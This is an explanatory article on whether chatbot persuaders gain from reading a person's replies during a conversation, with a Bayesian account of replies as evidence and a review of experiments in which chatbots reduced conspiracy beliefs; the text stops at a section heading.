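# Do AI persuaders learn from a person's replies during a conversation?

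## What a conversation gives a persuader that a single message does not

Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to write a fitting reply. They can also argue for a position, and researchers have tested how well they do it on subjects such as immigration policy, vaccines and conspiracy theories. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of studies made public between January 2022 and October 2025, defines persuasion as any deliberate attempt to move someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a chosen direction. Its measure of persuasion is the effect on the person, not how the text reads.

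Suppose a town plans to charge drivers for entering its centre, and a resident named Maya opposes the charge. She reads in a campaign leaflet that it would clean the air and speed up the buses. She partly agrees but still opposes it. A chatbot opens with the same points, and Maya replies that the air is not her problem. She drives her father to dialysis three times a week and would have to pay every time. The chatbot stops discussing the air and explains that the plan exempts hospital trips. When Maya answers that exemptions always mean forms, the chatbot describes how the hospital registers the number plate for her.

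The leaflet may well mention the exemption on its back page. But its author was writing for ten thousand households and had no reason to lead with it for Maya. The author also had no way of hearing about her objection to the forms, because she raised it only after her previous objection had been answered.

The chatbot is the persuader, and Maya is the persuadee, the person whose belief it is trying to change. The leaflet is a static message, a persuasive text that someone reads once and that cannot respond to its reader. A turn is one message from the persuadee plus the persuader's reply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) counts turns this way and reports a median of six turns in its persuasive conversations.

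An LLM writes each reply from the text in its context window, which is the text it can take in at one time. The software around the model puts the conversation so far into that window before every reply. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, for instance, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4 the full transcript each time they wanted its next message. Maya's remark about dialysis can affect the third message because it is still in the transcript. In-context adaptation is a change in what a model says because of earlier replies in the same conversation, without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

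Machine-learning researchers have a broader term, in-context learning. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe it as a model picking up new patterns from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Those examples usually pair an input with the right output, as in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026), but Maya's replies don't come with a right output.

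Personalization means giving the model facts about the persuadee before the conversation begins. A static message can have it too: in one of Argyle and colleagues' conditions GPT-4 wrote a single message from the respondent's own survey answers. And the facts can be richer than age and party. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked people to explain their attitude in an open text box and passed that explanation to some of the models. Had Maya filled in such a box she would probably have written about dialysis, and a letter could then have opened with the exemption. What belongs to conversation alone is therefore narrower than it first looks. It is whatever the persuadee reveals in response to something the persuader has just said, like the complaint about forms. (It need not be words. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in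 *Sensed but Not Told*, fed GPT-4 Turbo heart-rate and pupil measurements from the persuadee's headset at every turn.)

Training-time optimization improves a persuader with data from many past conversations, before the current one begins. A developer can adjust the model's weights so that it imitates successful conversations, or train a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a candidate reply will move the persuadee's belief. The persuader then drafts a dozen replies and sends the one with the best prediction. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used both methods. Their reward model used the conversation so far to score each draft, so training and the persuadee's replies can both shape the same message. But anything it had learned about which replies move people came from earlier conversations with other people.

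### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

Researchers usually measure persuasion by having the persuadee rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before the conversation and again afterwards. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "How much do you agree with the proposition shown?", with propositions such as "Social media are making people stupid."

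The change in one group's ratings is not enough, because people shift for reasons that have nothing to do with the argument. They read the statement more carefully the second time, or they guess what the researcher hopes to see. So researchers assign people at random either to persuasion or to a control group, and define the persuasive effect as the difference in average agreement afterwards:

$$E = \bar{y}_{\text{persuaded}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}$$

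If both groups start at 40, and the persuadees end at 51 and the control group at 42, the effect is 9 percentage points, not 11, because the control group also rose by 2. Many analyses also adjust for each person's starting rating, which makes the estimate more precise. Percentage points here are points on the agreement scale, not shares of people who switched sides. An effect of 9 can mean that everyone moved 9 points, or that three people in ten moved 30 and the rest did not move.

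The effect a persuasion study measures depends on what its control group does. A group that sees no message shows how far attitudes drift by themselves. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group instead chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. In Moore and colleagues' control condition, someone rating the statement about social media might discuss whether dogs are better than cats. Comparing persuaded participants with a control group like this removes the effect of chatting with a machine, but the remaining difference still includes everything else, such as the effects of the arguments, their length and any use the persuader makes of the replies. To find out what conversation adds to an argument, researchers also need a group that reads a static message for the same position, which they can compare with the group that talked to the persuader.

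Two ratings also show only that a belief moved, not at which message, so Moore and colleagues repeat the question after every message from the persuader. However, answering repeatedly may make people more conscious of the ratings they give. A rating taken straight after the last message gives little evidence of what the person will believe a month later, and Noels and colleagues found that later follow-ups were rare. Wei and colleagues recorded whether people changed their minds separately from whether they found the chatbot convincing, because the two are not the same.

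### Four things that change together

Unlike a leaflet, a conversation lets the persuader adapt to a person's replies. It also usually gives the person more text and facts, takes more of their time and attention, and adds the social pull of an exchange. An experiment that compares a long chat with a short text changes all four at once.

Brand and Stafford (2022), in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, point out that an earlier French study could not isolate the effect of letting people choose their questions. It compared a vaccine chatbot with 90 words from a government website, and the chatbot's users also read more, spent longer and could see reasons to trust the researchers. Brand and Stafford gave everybody the same statement about trust and four dialogues of 200 to 500 words each. Some participants picked their four from a stock of 20 and others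 got a random selection. Choosing made no detectable difference, but picking from a menu is a limited form of replying, since nobody could type an objection and no program composed an answer to one.

A conversation can contain far more text than a single message. The static messages in the 2025 experiments ran to 200 words. In the 2026 study the AI's replies averaged 294 words, so six of them come to nearly 1,800. More text leaves room for more facts. Researchers use "claim density" to mean the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The name is slightly misleading because this is a total, not a rate, so a longer conversation scores higher even if its sentences contain no more claims than those in a shorter one.

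A chatbot that makes many points can also seem to be listening. AI persuaders in the 2026 study made about 37 such claims per conversation. One explanation Hackenburg and colleagues offer for the link between claims and persuasion is that making more claims raises the chance that a person meets the argument they are most open to. A chatbot that made 37 points about the road charge would probably reach the hospital exemption whether or not Maya had mentioned her father, and a long enough leaflet would reach it too. In *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, Altay, Schwartz and colleagues (2022) made roughly this comparison with genetically modified food. Some participants saw all the arguments and rebuttals at once, while others selected the relevant ones through a chatbot.

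A conversation also takes more time and effort than a single message. Conversations in the 2025 experiments lasted nine minutes on average, while a 200-word message takes perhaps one minute to read. Writing an answer also takes thought, which psychologists call elaboration. The elaboration likelihood model, one of the theories that Argyle and colleagues set out to test, predicts that people who weigh an argument closely change their minds more, and for longer, than people who go by surface cues. Effort can also work against the persuader, because people who think hard about an unwelcome argument may use that effort to rebut it. Neither effect requires the persuader to read what the person writes. Maya would do the same thinking if she typed out her view of the charge between two fixed paragraphs and no one read it.

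The social pull is harder to isolate. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on why chatbots feel like company, includes politeness, empathy and responsiveness among the signals that language carries. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* traces the feeling of connection to the user's perception that the chatbot is responsive. A chatbot could create that perception without adapting its argument. It could say how hard the dialysis trips must be and then carry on about air quality as planned, and Maya might warm to it. But it would have needed her reply to write the sentence about the trips, so social pull and adaptation overlap in practice.

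Only the replies are feedback, meaning information that travels from persuadee to persuader and changes what the persuader sends next. The persuader can observe them, but they don't measure how far the belief has moved. Text, time and social pull act on the persuadee, and they could do so even if the persuader learned nothing. In principle, a yoked control can separate their effects from those of feedback. In this design, a comparison group reads messages from someone else's conversation, so the content is the same but doesn't respond to the reader. If people who read the chatbot's messages to Maya moved as far, on average, as people with a chatbot of their own, then the chatbot gained nothing from reading the replies. If they moved less, the result would be harder to interpret, because messages about a stranger's father are odd to read, and that alone could make them less persuasive.

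### Why it matters whether replies are feedback

AI systems tend to learn a skill sooner when a computer can check the results quickly and easily. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* calls this tendency verifier's law, which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is more verifiable when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results contain little noise, and solutions are easy to rank. Code with thorough tests does well on nearly all of these criteria.

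Belief change is easy to rank because people rate their belief from 0 to 100, but it does badly on most of the other criteria. Each check requires a person and about ten minutes of conversation, plus months of waiting if the aim is a lasting change. Argyle and colleagues paid each respondent $3, and at that rate the 56,283 conversations behind the 2025 reward model would have cost about $169,000. Noise is probably a worse problem than cost. In the 2026 study, each of the main groups of human persuaders held about a thousand conversations, and the 95% intervals around the AI's lead over them were still about ±1.5 points. A developer can learn very little from one person's before-and-after ratings about whether a particular sentence helped.

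In a conversation, a persuader gets a reply at every turn, at no extra cost, from the person whose belief it is trying to change. If it could tell from those replies what was working, it could change course by its third message, without a survey or retraining. That would remove only part of the obstacle, because "fair point" may be mere politeness, and the persuader has no rating to check it against. Some developers instead use a simulated persuadee, a program (usually another LLM) that stands in for the human and makes practice conversations cheap. Moore and colleagues warn that if such a program does not respond to persuasion the way people do, studying it will reveal only artifacts of the simulation.

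LLMs have become good persuaders despite this obstacle. In the 2026 study, they beat even championship debaters in text conversations. Skilful use of replies might explain that, but so might a wide knowledge of facts and very fast typing. If the persuasion comes mainly from the text itself, a long page could achieve most of the same effect, and taking the replies away would weaken it only slightly. But if LLMs persuade by using replies well, they should become more persuasive as they get better at understanding people, even if nobody trains them to persuade.

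That leaves two questions for the experiments. Does seeing a person's replies make an AI more persuasive when the amount of text, the time spent and the social pull are the same? If so, how does that gain compare with the gain from training the AI beforehand on other people's conversations?

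## How replies could work as feedback: a formal account

When the chatbot starts arguing with Maya, it has no record of why she opposes the charge. Decision theory describes a problem like this with a hidden state, actions, observations and a reward. The hidden state $\theta$ is how strongly Maya opposes the charge and why. The actions are the messages the chatbot could send, and the observations are her replies. The reward $R$ is the change in her rating over the conversation, counted as positive if she moves towards the position the chatbot argues for.

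Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a small language model as the persuader in a problem of this form. A second language model played the persuadee, with a prompt that gave it a psychological profile, such as whether to resist out of firm conviction or out of dislike of pressure. The persuader saw only the conversation. Most of the outcome reward depended on the persuadee's final decision: +3 for full acceptance, +1 for acceptance with a condition, −1 for no decision and −3 for a refusal.

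### A reply is an observation, not a reward

If Maya writes "fair enough, I hadn't thought of that", the persuader has some evidence about her state of mind, but it doesn't have a rating in points, because nobody asks her for one outside an experiment.

This rules out ordinary trial and error during the conversation. *Can large language models explore in-context?*, a 2024 paper, tests language models on multi-armed bandits, problems in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. The agent sees the reward from each choice and has to divide its choices between exploring (trying an option to learn its reward) and exploiting (taking the best option so far). A persuader has the same trade-off but doesn't see the rewards, so it has to infer from Maya's words whether its last message worked.

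Liu and colleagues avoided the problem in training by questioning a copy of the conversation. After each reply, they asked the persuadee model three yes-or-no questions in a new copy (one was whether it felt more open to the proposal than before) and measured the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". They used the change in those probabilities as a reward for every turn. They deleted each copy after the questions, and the persuader never saw the answers. People such as Maya can't be copied, so this method can't be used with them. Moore and colleagues' ratings after each message are the nearest human equivalent, and they too are measured separately from the reply.

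### How a reply changes the estimate

What a persuader can do with a reply is revise its estimate of the hidden state. Bayes' rule gives the correct revision. In words: take the probability that each possible reason had before the reply, multiply it by how likely this reply would be from someone with that reason, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. In symbols, with $m_t$ for the message at turn $t$, $o_t$ for the reply to it and $h_t$ for the whole conversation up to that reply:

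$$P(\theta \mid h_t) \propto P(o_t \mid \theta, h_{t-1}, m_t) \times P(\theta \mid h_{t-1})$$

The last factor is the prior, the one before it is the likelihood, and the left-hand side is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next turn. In this form, the rule treats $\theta$ as fixed. It makes sense to treat Maya's reasons that way, but her belief should change if the persuasion works, and a full model would need another step to predict that change.

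The likelihood is hard to specify for free text, because no one has data on how often people who worry about paperwork write "exemptions always mean forms". *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) instead uses a language model to score how well the conversation fits each of the six orders of priority the other negotiator could have. A separate module then turns the scores into a posterior. The paper calls them compatibility scores because they may not be true likelihoods.

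(The name "Bayesian persuasion" belongs to a different theory, in which the persuadee does the updating. In He, Liu and colleagues' *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the persuader already knows the hidden fact, such as whether a car is any good, and the persuadee has to work out how far to trust what it says.)

### An invented example

Suppose a person opposes the road charge for exactly one of three reasons. Reason A has probability 0.5, B has 0.3 and C has 0.2. A message that answers the person's actual reason moves their belief by 12 points, and a message that answers one of the others moves it by 3. These numbers are invented.

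A persuader with one message and no replies should answer A. It will be right half the time:

$$0.5 \times 12 + 0.5 \times 3 = 7.5$$

Now let it ask first. People name their true reason 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives these posteriors:

| Reason named in the reply | How often this happens | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
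| A | 45% | 89% | 7% | 4% |
| B | 31% | 16% | 77% | 6% |
| C | 24% | 21% | 12% | 67% |

Whatever the person names is the most probable reason, so the persuader should answer it. It will be right 80% of the time:

$$0.8 \times 12 + 0.2 \times 3 = 10.2$$

The question was worth 2.7 points. The persuader could instead send one long message that answers A, B and C. That message is certain to include the right answer, so it yields 12 points minus some loss for length. The loss occurs because people skim long texts and weak points dilute strong ones. If it is under 1.8 points, the long message yields more than asking.

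So a complete message can substitute for adapting to replies. Perfectly honest replies would raise the yield from asking only to 12, which is what the complete message achieves before its loss. Adaptation can therefore beat a complete message by at most the amount that message loses by being long. It can beat a single guess by up to 4.5 points. Two experimenters could get very different but correct estimates of the value of conversation if one compares a chatbot with a short leaflet and the other compares it with an exhaustive one.

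A reply helps the persuader only if it could change the next message. Suppose that, in the same example, reason A has probability 0.9 and B and C have 0.05 each. Guessing A now yields 11.1 points. If the persuader asks and the person names B, A is still more than twice as likely as B, so the persuader should answer A anyway, and the information gained from asking doesn't make the message more persuasive.

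### What weakens the signal

Real replies are often less informative than a stated reason that is right 80% of the time. If the stated reason is right only 60% of the time, asking yields 8.4 points, 0.9 more than guessing. Below about 45%, asking yields nothing extra, because no reply would make the persuader switch from A. A polite reply such as "That's interesting" is about equally likely from people with any of the three reasons, so it leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. An insincere reply can be worse. Someone who doesn't want to pay may prefer to talk about fairness to the poor, and the persuader will then answer the wrong reason with more confidence than before.

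A good reader of people would allow for this by estimating the speaker's style along with the reason. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do so. Simulated patients described symptoms over several turns, some exaggerating and others playing things down. The strongest of the seven open models came to put about 80% probability on the patient's true style. The models did not reliably correct for style when judging how urgent the case was, although telling a model its own best guess about the style helped several of them. When patients reported accurately, five of the seven models gave the correct urgency a lower probability if they had to talk to the patient than if they were given the same facts directly. The models were Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which are old by now, and the two largest showed no clear loss.

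Asking uses up a turn and can use up some of the person's patience. The median conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study had six turns, so a message that only asks would use up a sixth of it. In the invented example, asking stops being worthwhile if these losses total more than 2.7 points. A persuader can reduce them by arguing and asking in the same message, or by arguing for its best guess and watching how the person responds. Liu and colleagues' trained persuader was not instructed to ask first, but it put an open question about the persuadee's concerns into roughly 80% of its first messages. It then asked much less and moved on to concrete plans and requests for a decision. It won full acceptance in 52.5% of conversations, against 35.8% for a version trained on outcomes alone. However, its persuadees were all language models, which may be more forthcoming about their concerns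 than people are.

Before LLMs were in common use, *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) tested a system that argued with people about university tuition fees. The system used a short personality test and some personal details to predict how each person would rank their concerns, instead of asking for the ranking, because too many questions could make people disengage. During the conversation, people picked their objections from a menu. The system updated a model of their beliefs and searched ahead for the most promising counterargument. A comparison system picked a relevant counterargument at random.

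On a scale from −3 to 3, the 126 people who argued with the strategic system moved by 0.162 on average, and the 119 who argued with the random one moved by 0.139 (2.7 and 2.3 points on a 0–100 scale). Only the first change was statistically significant, but the averages are so close that this is weak evidence that the systems differ. In the conversations where the system had answered every objection, the random version moved people more (0.203 against 0.165). People's own choices partly determined whether they ended up in that subset, which could bias the comparison. Still, the result is roughly what one would expect if covering all the objections accounts for most of the persuasion.

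### What training learns instead

Training-time optimization has the thing that a conversation lacks, a measured reward. What it doesn't have is Maya. A developer looks for the weights $w$ that give the highest average reward over $N$ past persuadees:

$$\max_w \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i(w)$$

Averaging makes the noisy ratings usable. If people's ratings vary by 15 points for reasons unrelated to the argument (again an invented figure), the average over a thousand conversations varies by only about half a point, which is precise enough to tell a message worth 7.5 points from one worth 10.2.

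But the same averaging removes what is specific to one person. In the invented example, training could show that half the population has reason A and that a certain answer to it is worth 12 points, but the persuader needs a reply to learn that this particular person has reason C. Past outcomes therefore supply the prior and the value of each answer, while replies in the current conversation show which answer to use.

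Training can also make a model better at adapting. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* explains that a Bayesian predictor adapts faster, on average, than any other predictor to tasks drawn from the distribution it was built for. Training a network to predict well across many different tasks pushes it to approximate such a predictor. Similarly, a persuader trained on many different people could learn to work out a new person quickly, provided that person resembles somebody in the training data. So the gains from training and adaptation can't necessarily be added together, because part of the gain from training may come from better adaptation.

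### In-context learning as approximate inference

An LLM contains no table of probabilities for Maya's reasons. The argument that it might nevertheless behave as if it had one starts from how it learned. Its training text came from many kinds of writers and situations, and predicting the next word is easier after working out which kind of text this is. *Everything Is Prediction* writes the idea as a formula, where $x_{1:t}$ is the text so far and $z$ is the unseen situation behind it:

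$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \int p(x_{t+1} \mid z)\, p(z \mid x_{1:t})\, dz$$

The model's prediction is an average over possible situations, weighted by how probable each one is given the text. If $z$ includes "a carer who hates paperwork", Maya's remark about forms raises the weight on that situation, which changes the next message. Real models only approximate this. For instance, their predictions shift when someone reorders the examples in a prompt, even when the order carries no information.

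Researchers have to measure how good the approximation is. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) did so in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, models recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and were then shown which flight the user preferred. Exact Bayesian updating was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B was right 37% of the time after one round and again after five, barely above the 33% expected from chance. Most of the other models, which included GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also improved little after the first round. Extending the task to 30 rounds did not help much, and neither did asking the models to reason step by step.

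Training fixed much of this. After learning to imitate the exact Bayesian system, the same Gemma model went from 57% to 76% over the five rounds, and it also improved on hotels and online shopping. It did better than a copy trained on the correct answers, presumably because those answers don't show how to guess sensibly under uncertainty.

With 500 human users, the untrained models did well from the start but still did not improve. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to people's predictable tastes, such as a preference for cheap flights. A model that assumes everyone wants the cheapest flight can seem perceptive without having learned anything about the user. Similarly, a chatbot that raises Maya's main worry may simply have raised the most common one.

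Newer models do learn from longer conversations. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, gave models from 2026 a request from a user with a mistaken belief and asked them to identify the belief. Averaged over four subject areas, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55 out of 100 with no conversation, 66 after five turns and 69 after ten. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 52 to 62 to 68, and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 58 to 61 to 66. So the finding of a plateau after one round is probably out of date, though *BASIS* used a different task, with synthetic users and another language model marking the answers.

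A more persistent weakness is that models often fail to act on what they infer. When Ruan and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to work out the user's belief and use it, its solutions scored 13 points higher on average than when they simply asked for help. The model could evidently make the inference but often didn't apply it. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, found a similar gap in the flight models. They decoded estimates of the user's preferences from the network's internal activity. In the model trained on correct answers, those estimates held more information than the model used in its recommendations. The model trained on Bayesian guesses made better use of its estimates.

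The same problem arises with asking good questions. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to copy the questions of a Bayesian system, which always picks the question with the highest expected information. On a film task, the trained model asked useful questions but then recommended the user's best film only 8.5% of the time. This rose to 34.5% when they also trained the model to write down its estimate of the user's tastes before each step. Unlike Qiu and colleagues, they found no transfer to a new type of task. Qiu and colleagues' tasks (flights, hotels and shopping) all involve guessing tastes from choices, while Li, Chang and Garcia's (films, hidden circuits and word guessing) have less in common. It is still unknown whether persuasion is similar enough to anything in an LLM's ordinary training for the skill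 to carry over.

### What the model predicts

The formal account does not say whether chatbots profit from replies, but it does say where the profit should be largest if they do.

Adaptation should help more when people's objections vary. In the invented example, if the three reasons are equally likely, guessing yields 6 points and asking still yields 10.2, a gain of 4.2. The gain is zero when nine people in ten share a reason. An experiment covering many topics should therefore find that a responsive persuader has a bigger advantage on topics where people disagree with the persuader for different reasons.

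Adaptation should also help more when messages are short, because a persuader with 50 words has to choose what to answer, while one with 300 can answer nearly everything. If a responsive chatbot's advantage over a yoked control stays the same at every message length, it probably comes from something other than picking the right argument, such as the person's feeling of being heard.

Finally, the gain should be larger when later turns can build on earlier ones, because what the persuader learns early can improve more of its messages. Its lead over a yoked control should therefore start small and widen, perhaps levelling off once the person has revealed their main objection. A persuader that merely worked through a list of good points would also move people further with every turn, but the yoked control would do the same, so the lead would not widen.

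## Experiments in which chatbots reduced conspiracy beliefs

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret work of powerful people. Many psychologists think such theories satisfy needs like certainty or control, and that believers therefore ignore evidence against them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that the evidence believers had seen was too general. Believers often know their theory in detail, and two people can believe the same one for different reasons, so a general rebuttal may not address what convinced either of them. Because these reasons vary so much, the formal account predicts a large gain from adapting to the person.

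### The 2024 study

Costello and colleagues recruited American adults online for two experiments. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible, then the evidence or events that led them to believe it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the two answers in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that summary from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who had described a genuine conspiracy theory and rated the summary 50 or higher.

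In the treatment group, GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk the person out of the theory. Its instructions contained the theory, the person's reasons and their rating. The software also used what the person had already written as their first message in the conversation. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's messages were often hundreds of words long. The control group had a similar conversation with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. Afterwards, everyone rated the same sentence again.

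Belief in the theory fell by about 20% of its starting level in the treatment group, so someone who started at 80 would end at about 64. In the original analysis, the treatment group's belief fell 16.8 points more than the control group's in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

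Belief also fell in theories tied to strong political loyalties, by 10.6 points for fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and 11.8 points for the COVID-19 pandemic. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their worldview. A later experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 1,224 US adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. The conversations reduced that belief compared with two control conditions, and people who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to view them more favourably.

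A few participants (1.2%) named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments on mind control. GPT-4 Turbo had the same instructions and number of rounds with them as with everyone else (three), but their belief did not detectably fall. The group was so small that the estimate for it alone is nearly useless, though it did differ significantly from the effect on everyone else. This difference suggests that the conversations worked only when the model had good evidence to offer. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims, taken from conversations on the main types of theory, and rated 127 true and one misleading.

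### How long the change lasted

Costello and colleagues contacted participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months. Both times, average belief in the treatment group was within one point of its level right after the conversation. About 14% of people did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

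The conversations also slightly reduced belief in 15 conspiracy theories that the chatbot had not discussed. Average belief fell by 3.1 points immediately and was still 2.5 points below its starting level two months later.

Results like these make it unlikely that people were just being polite to the chatbot or trying to please the researchers. Costello and colleagues also take the persistence of the effect as a sign that people thought the arguments through, since psychologists associate careful thought with lasting change. But people can also think carefully about something they read. Without a group that read a text and answered the same questions two months later, the persistence doesn't show whether the exchange itself contributed.

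### The expression of concern and the correction

In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers to a problem while the journal looks into it. According to Phelan's summary in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the screening criteria in the paper did not match those in the analysis code, and an error in merging code had added spliced rows to the public dataset. The authors told *Science* that their corrected analysis matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

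According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had already reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Costello told the site that none of the conclusions would change.

In September 2026 the authors added corrected data to the study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The corrected samples contain 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, 96 fewer in total than the 2,190 in the original abstract. Of these, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation, and the reduction is still about 20%. The more detailed figures above come from the original analysis and could change slightly. *Science* does not appear to have published the correction by early December 2026.

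### What the model knew before it wrote anything

Most of the personalization in these conversations came from the reasons people wrote on the survey page before the chat began. A static message could have used those reasons just as well.

The model sent three messages, and in-context adaptation was possible only in the last two, because the person had not yet replied to anything the model said when it wrote the first. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the procedure with GPT-4, which wrote an average of 1,226 words per conversation, including 445 in the first message. More than a third of the text was therefore written before the model had any feedback to use.

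In the 2024 study, the control group read no evidence about their own theories, and no group read a static message. The result alone therefore does not show that the reduction in belief came from anything the model learned during the conversation.

The dialogue still got the credit, understandably. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, calls the study an important methodological advance for research on corrections, which had relied mostly on static material. The effects also looked much larger than earlier ones, at 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations (the usual spread of people's ratings), compared with the average of 0.16 that Costello and colleagues cite for earlier attempts.

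That comparison overstates the chatbot's advantage. Everyone in the sample started between 50 and 100 on the belief scale, which makes the spread small and the standardized effect large. The 16.8-point change in the first experiment equals 1.15 standard deviations because the standard deviation was only about 15 points. With a standard deviation of 25, roughly the spread after the conversation in the 2026 replication, the same change would equal 0.7 standard deviations. The remaining gap is still large, but the earlier corrections differed from the chatbot in many ways besides being static. They were often short, and few addressed the reader's own evidence.

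### Changing one feature at a time

The first experiment in *Just the Facts* tested which features the effect depends on. It had 1,290 participants, all of whom believed a conspiracy theory, and eight arms (groups that each received a different version). In every arm, participants had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4.

| Arm | What changed | People | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
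| Baseline | Nothing; this arm closely followed the 2024 procedure | 333 | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | The model had to inform people, not persuade them | 127 | 11.6 |
| Concise | The model had to keep its messages short | 137 | 13.8 |
| Overt | People knew the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | People expected a debate with the AI | 131 | 11.9 |
| Abstracted Summary | The sentence they rated left out their own evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
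| Belief-First Rating | They rated their belief before describing the evidence for it | 137 | 10.3 |
| No Facts | The model could not use evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |

Only the No Facts arm differed clearly from the baseline. These are falls from before to after, since the experiment had no control group. A control group in the second experiment fell by 1.4 points, so the real effect of the No Facts conversations may be smaller still. (An earlier version of the paper, *Just the facts*, with 1,297 people, reported no effect in that arm at all.)

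The model in the No Facts arm still had to say that the theory was false, but it filled the rest of its messages with stories, comparisons and appeals to feeling. It told one believer in the Illuminati that running the world in secret would be like organizing a potluck dinner for thousands of guests. Its conversations contained about 7 factual claims on average, compared with 26 in the baseline. On average, fewer than one of those 7 was a concrete claim about an event, a document or a finding.

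None of the eight arms was designed to limit tailoring or interaction. In all of them, the model received the person's written reasons first and could read every reply. But the No Facts arm probably limited the use of replies, because a model that may not rebut anything can't answer objections. About 24% of the people in that arm complained that the AI had strayed off topic or engaged only superficially, compared with 4% in the other arms. One wrote that it "didn't really address my questions". The drop from 10.9 points to 3.8 therefore reflects the loss of answers as well as facts. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the No Facts instruction removed several things, including source citations and precision, and that "facts" is shorthand for all of them.

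The results are more informative about whether persuasion depends on rapport. GPT-4o rated the model's first messages much lower on building rapport in the Just-the-Facts and Concise arms than in the baseline. People's beliefs fell at least as much in those two arms, so a warm tone was evidently not essential.

The effect also doesn't require people to know that they are talking to a machine. In an experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*) found that those who believed they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much as those who knew it was an AI. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, the effect was about 2 points larger for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale, but people with low trust still moved by about 11 points.

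The Concise arm is harder to interpret. The model wrote half as many words and made a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss of effect. The baseline conversations may have contained more than anyone needed, or the model may have used information about the person to keep the points that mattered and drop the others. Under the formal account, a good adaptive persuader with little space would do the latter. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a short message that the model wrote without access to the person's reasons.

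Each arm also had too few people for any of these comparisons to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the baseline effect. The experiment could easily have missed a feature that contributed 2 or 3 points.

The second experiment used GPT-5.2 with 903 people. Belief fell by 14.6 points in the conversations about the theory and by 1.4 points in the control conversations. After adjustment for starting beliefs, the difference was about 13 points. A single tailored message, with no exchange, produced an estimated 79% of that effect.

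GPT-5.2 is much more capable than the GPT-4 Turbo of early 2024, but its effect lies between the two effects found in the original study. If chatbots persuaded people mainly by using their replies skillfully, one might have expected a larger effect from GPT-5.2. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the participants and some of the procedures differed, and a better model has little opportunity to use replies more skillfully in three short rounds.

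### When there are few facts to offer

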